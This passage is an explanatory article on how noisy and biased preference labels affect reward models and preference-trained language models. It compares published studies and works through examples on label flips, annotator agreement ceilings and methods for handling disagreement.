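The flips also add to the mistakes already in the data. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30 percent at random leaves 40 percent wrong, compared with 30 percent for a dataset that started with no errors.

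### Why accuracy survives while confidence shrinks

Suppose a share p of labels favours response A, and a developer flips each label with probability f. The new share is

½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

With f = 0.3, a preference of 84.5 percent for A becomes 63.8 percent. A is still preferred, so a reward model with enough data still gives it the higher score. The difference between the scores falls from 1.695 to 0.567, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

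As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards one half. For UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original reward model was overconfident, and the noise made it less so without adding any information about the responses.

Flipping also makes each label less informative. If a fraction f of the labels is flipped, detecting a preference in close pairs takes about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels.

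| Labels flipped | A preference of 84.5% becomes | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.6% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 70.7% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 63.8% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56.9% | 25 times |
| 45% | 53.5% | 100 times |

By this estimate, flipping 30 percent of labels does as much harm as halving the dataset 2.6 times. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 percent on average, depending on the model. At that rate, the flips should lower accuracy by 6 to 12 percent. The measured drop was 6 to 15 percent.

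### Errors that follow a pattern

A reward model can average out random label flips because nothing in the text predicts them, but it can't average out a bias that all annotators share. In the hypothetical example below, one dataset has 30 percent of its labels flipped at random. In the other, annotators always pick the more confident response, which is the worse one in 20 percent of pairs. The last two rows assume unlimited training data.

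| | Random flips | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 70% | 80% |
| Raw agreement | 58% | 100% |
| Repeat agreement | 58% | 100% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new labels from the same annotators | 70% | 100% |
| How often the reward model picks the better response | 100% | 80% |

The biased dataset has more correct labels and higher reliability scores, but it trains the worse reward model. Testing on more labels from the same annotators would hide this. Random-flip experiments therefore can't show that a dataset is safe from the errors annotators actually make, many of which probably depend on length, tone or position.

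### From reward models to language models

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) conclude that training is "highly sensitive" to noise, and that increasing noise by 10 percentage points can lower performance by up to 30 points. This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues.

They measured the language model instead of the reward model. They trained a large "gold" reward model on human preferences about summaries and assistant replies, and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model then wrote pairs of responses, which the gold model labelled with a chosen amount of noise. They trained on these labels with direct preference optimization and counted how often the trained model's responses scored higher than those of the model it started from.

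An extra 10 points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30 percent, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40 percent. The win rate was still above one half at 45 percent noise but fell below it when the labels were completely random.

The two studies therefore mostly agree about moderate noise. Gao and colleagues' dramatic figure comes from the range where the number of labels needed rises fastest. They also added noise to labels that were perfect by the gold model's standard, whereas Shen and colleagues flipped human labels that already contained errors.

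The outcome measured probably explains much of the remaining difference. In direct preference optimization, a smaller score difference between two responses changes the language model less, even if the same response is still preferred. With the setting Gao and colleagues used, training on a preference of 84.5 percent would ideally make the better response about 30 times more likely, relative to the other, than it was before. Flipping 30 percent of the labels reduces that factor to about three, a change that a test of accuracy would not detect.

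They tried three kinds of noise:

- random flips
- choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so mistakes are more common on close pairs
- random errors in the score of each response

All three types of noise did similar harm, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the amount matters rather than the type. But none of them favours a particular kind of response, so the conclusion doesn't extend to biases that annotators share. The gold model would also count any bias it had learned from the human data as correct.

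An auditor shouldn't treat a disagreement rate as an error rate. Gao and colleagues describe 19 to 37 percent of crowdworkers' preferences in one benchmark as noisy because they differ from the reference labels. But under the simple model used earlier to derive accuracy from agreement, two equally accurate people who disagree 30 percent of the time are each wrong only about 18 percent of the time.

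### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Lv and colleagues describe their experts' agreement of 71.4 percent as "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their best model matched 65.68 percent of the test labels. They conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limits.

A model can match an annotator's labels more often than two annotators agree with each other. In the noisy dataset from an earlier section, each annotator picks the better response 75 percent of the time, so two annotators agree 62.5 percent of the time. A model that always picks the better response matches a single annotator's label 75 percent of the time. The model scores higher because only one person's mistakes can cause a mismatch with it, whereas either person's mistakes can cause two annotators to disagree.

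The argument holds even when there is no right answer. If a share p of annotators prefers A, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always picks the more popular response matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This is the ceiling, and it is never lower than the agreement rate. The result assumes that the annotators come from one pool and label independently, and that the model can predict which response is more popular.

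For forced choices, the highest chance-corrected score a model can reach against single labels lies between kappa and the square root of kappa. It equals kappa if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and the square root of kappa if all pairs are equally difficult.

These two extremes give the following ranges for Lv and colleagues' data.

| Comparison | Unanimous pairs and coin tosses | All pairs equally difficult |
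|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| One expert with the majority of three others | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| Best possible model with one expert | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| Best possible model with the majority of three experts | 71.4% | 92.1% |

Each test label is the majority vote of at least three experts, so the last row applies. The model could be 6 or 26 points below its ceiling, and we can't determine which from the agreement rate. The test set is a tenth of the data, about 565 pairs, which adds a margin of error of about 4 points. A fairer human benchmark would be how often another expert agrees with the majority labels on the test pairs.

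*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulations to test the claim that a model can't agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two annotators sorted items into two classes, and their choices depended partly on one measured feature and partly on chance. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. Under the square-root rule, the upper limit for the model's kappa is 0.40, the square root of 0.16.

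The model still usually beat the agreement rate when the annotators had different thresholds for the two classes, but fell below it when the model lacked a feature that strongly influenced the annotators. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, from six papers, that exceeded human agreement. Their first simulation also applies to repeat agreement, because its two annotators behave identically and could be one person labelling twice.

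The paper adds that agreement still predicts performance, with a correlation of 0.48 across 100 simulations. But every simulation used the same kind of annotators. The correlation arose because chance made some sets of test labels cleaner than others, so it isn't evidence that datasets with higher agreement train better models.

If labels contain mistakes, a model's measured accuracy can understate its true accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. The bound fails if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes. In the shared-bias example, the reward model scores 100 percent against the labels but is right only 80 percent of the time.

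### What imperfect labels can still buy

Lv and colleagues also used their model to train AI systems that write research reports. For each question, the model writes a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. An AI judge scores reports against the rubric, and those scores are the reward in training. The table compares rubrics from different sources, all used with the same starting system and workflow.

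| Source of the rubrics | How often they favour the report experts preferred | Trained system's benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | – | 41.8 |
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Model trained with the experts' preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

Labels with a kappa of only 0.428 were therefore good enough to produce a clearly better training signal. But the benefit didn't rise steadily with accuracy. The 12-point gain in accuracy between the second and third rows raised the benchmark score by half a point, while the next 5 points raised it by almost six. The rubrics may differ in other useful ways, and AI judges supplied the benchmark scores, so a developer can't use these results to predict how much each point of accuracy will improve a model.

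### Dropping, weighting or predicting disagreement

Developers can drop contested pairs, give them less weight, or train a reward model to predict the disagreement. Studies of these methods measure different things and use different judges.

| Method | What improved | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping close pairs (Gao and colleagues) | Win rate, except with random flips | The gold reward model |
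| Dropping labels that form cycles (Yu and colleagues) | Transitivity, and slightly the agreement with people | Majorities of human annotators |
| Weighting by reliability (Huang and colleagues) | Most benchmark scores | AI judges |
| Predicting a distribution (Zhang and colleagues) | Detection of diverging preferences | All annotators' labels |

Dropping close pairs helps if they contain most of the mistakes. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the gold model was at least 80 percent confident. This improved the win rate for two of the three kinds of noise, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with the third kind, random flips, which are just as common on obvious pairs. A threshold of 99 percent removed so much data that performance fell.

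However, the gold model also supplied the original labels and judged the results, and real developers have no such model. Huang and colleagues ran a more realistic test on MultiPref by removing the pairs annotators said they were least confident about. The results were mixed, as the next table shows.

Weighting lets contested pairs count for less without discarding them. Huang and colleagues estimated a label for each pair, then weighted the pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agreed. The weights differ fairly little. In the version used for the main results, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50.

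Across both datasets, the full method improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores, 15 of them significantly, and the other four fell by at most 1.1 points. The largest gains came with a training method that had performed badly on HelpSteer2. For one model trained this way, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 6.1 to 26.1 percent, still below the 36.9 percent the model scored before any preference training.

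The method changes several things at once, so the next table separates them for one model trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and one corrected for answer length.

| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Simple vote, least confident pairs dropped | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |
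| Simple vote, with weights | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Reliability-based labels, no weights | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Reliability-based labels and weights | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Weights alone made little difference. Most of the gain came from the new labels, which also mark more pairs as ties. The method drops ties before training, so the extra ties shrank the training set by about a fifth. The "weighting" result therefore also includes any effect of dropping those pairs. To separate the two effects, the researchers could train on the simple-vote labels for exactly the pairs their method kept.

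Predicting a distribution preserves information about annotator disagreement. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each response a mean score and a variance. The model learns to predict what share of annotators will call a pair of responses a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. A large variance suggests that people will disagree about the response.

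This left accuracy almost unchanged. On MultiPref it was 66.4 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. But it improved the detection of pairs with strongly opposed preferences, raising AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615. AUROC here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen such pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

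Part of this gain comes from a baseline that did worse than guessing. The researchers took a small score difference as a sign of disagreement, but single-score models often gave large differences to diverging pairs. Nemotron, a large reward model, had an AUROC of 0.400. Treating large differences as the sign of disagreement would have given 0.600, nearly as good as the new method. Reversing the rule this way might not work on other data, and on HelpSteer2 it would barely have beaten guessing.

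Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the detected pairs or handling them separately in training. They tested the detector only on finding divisive pairs and benchmark prompts, so their results don't show that using it in training produces a better language model.

**The choice of test labels can decide which method scores higher.** Suppose annotators agree on 60 percent of test pairs and split on the rest, and we compare a reward model trained only on pairs where annotators agreed with one trained on all pairs.

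| Test pairs | Trained on agreed pairs | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed pairs only | 90% | 87% |
| Contested pairs only | 50% | 62% |
| All pairs | 74% | 77% |

A developer who filters both the training and test sets would choose the first model, although the second does better on the full range of pairs. HelpSteer2's original release excluded the most disputed samples, so a test set drawn from it has this problem.

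Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks use only prompts on which annotators largely agree, because AI judges pick winners even where people are divided. In their tests, a judge named a winner on 73.8 percent of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1 percent of the pairs they agreed on. The recommendation makes sense for comparing general ability, but a developer comparing ways to handle disagreement also needs the contested pairs, with every annotator's label.

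### Whether circular choices predict anything

None of these studies tests whether zeta or the number of majority cycles in human data predicts the quality of a reward model. Yu and colleagues come closest, but they filtered labels from an AI judge, and the model they trained on the remaining labels agreed only slightly more with people. The evidence on repeat agreement is also limited, because Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a model after removing inconsistent annotators.

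A developer could test zeta directly by having every annotator judge the same 100 sets of three responses, then training one reward model on labels from the annotators with the fewest circular triads and another on labels from those with the most. Both training sets would contain the same ordinary pairs, with one label per pair, and the developer would test both models on pairs labelled by other people. Annotators with more circular triads may also be more careless or disagree more with their colleagues, so the developer would need to match the two groups on repeat agreement and raw agreement. Otherwise, if the first group's model did better, transitivity might not be the reason.
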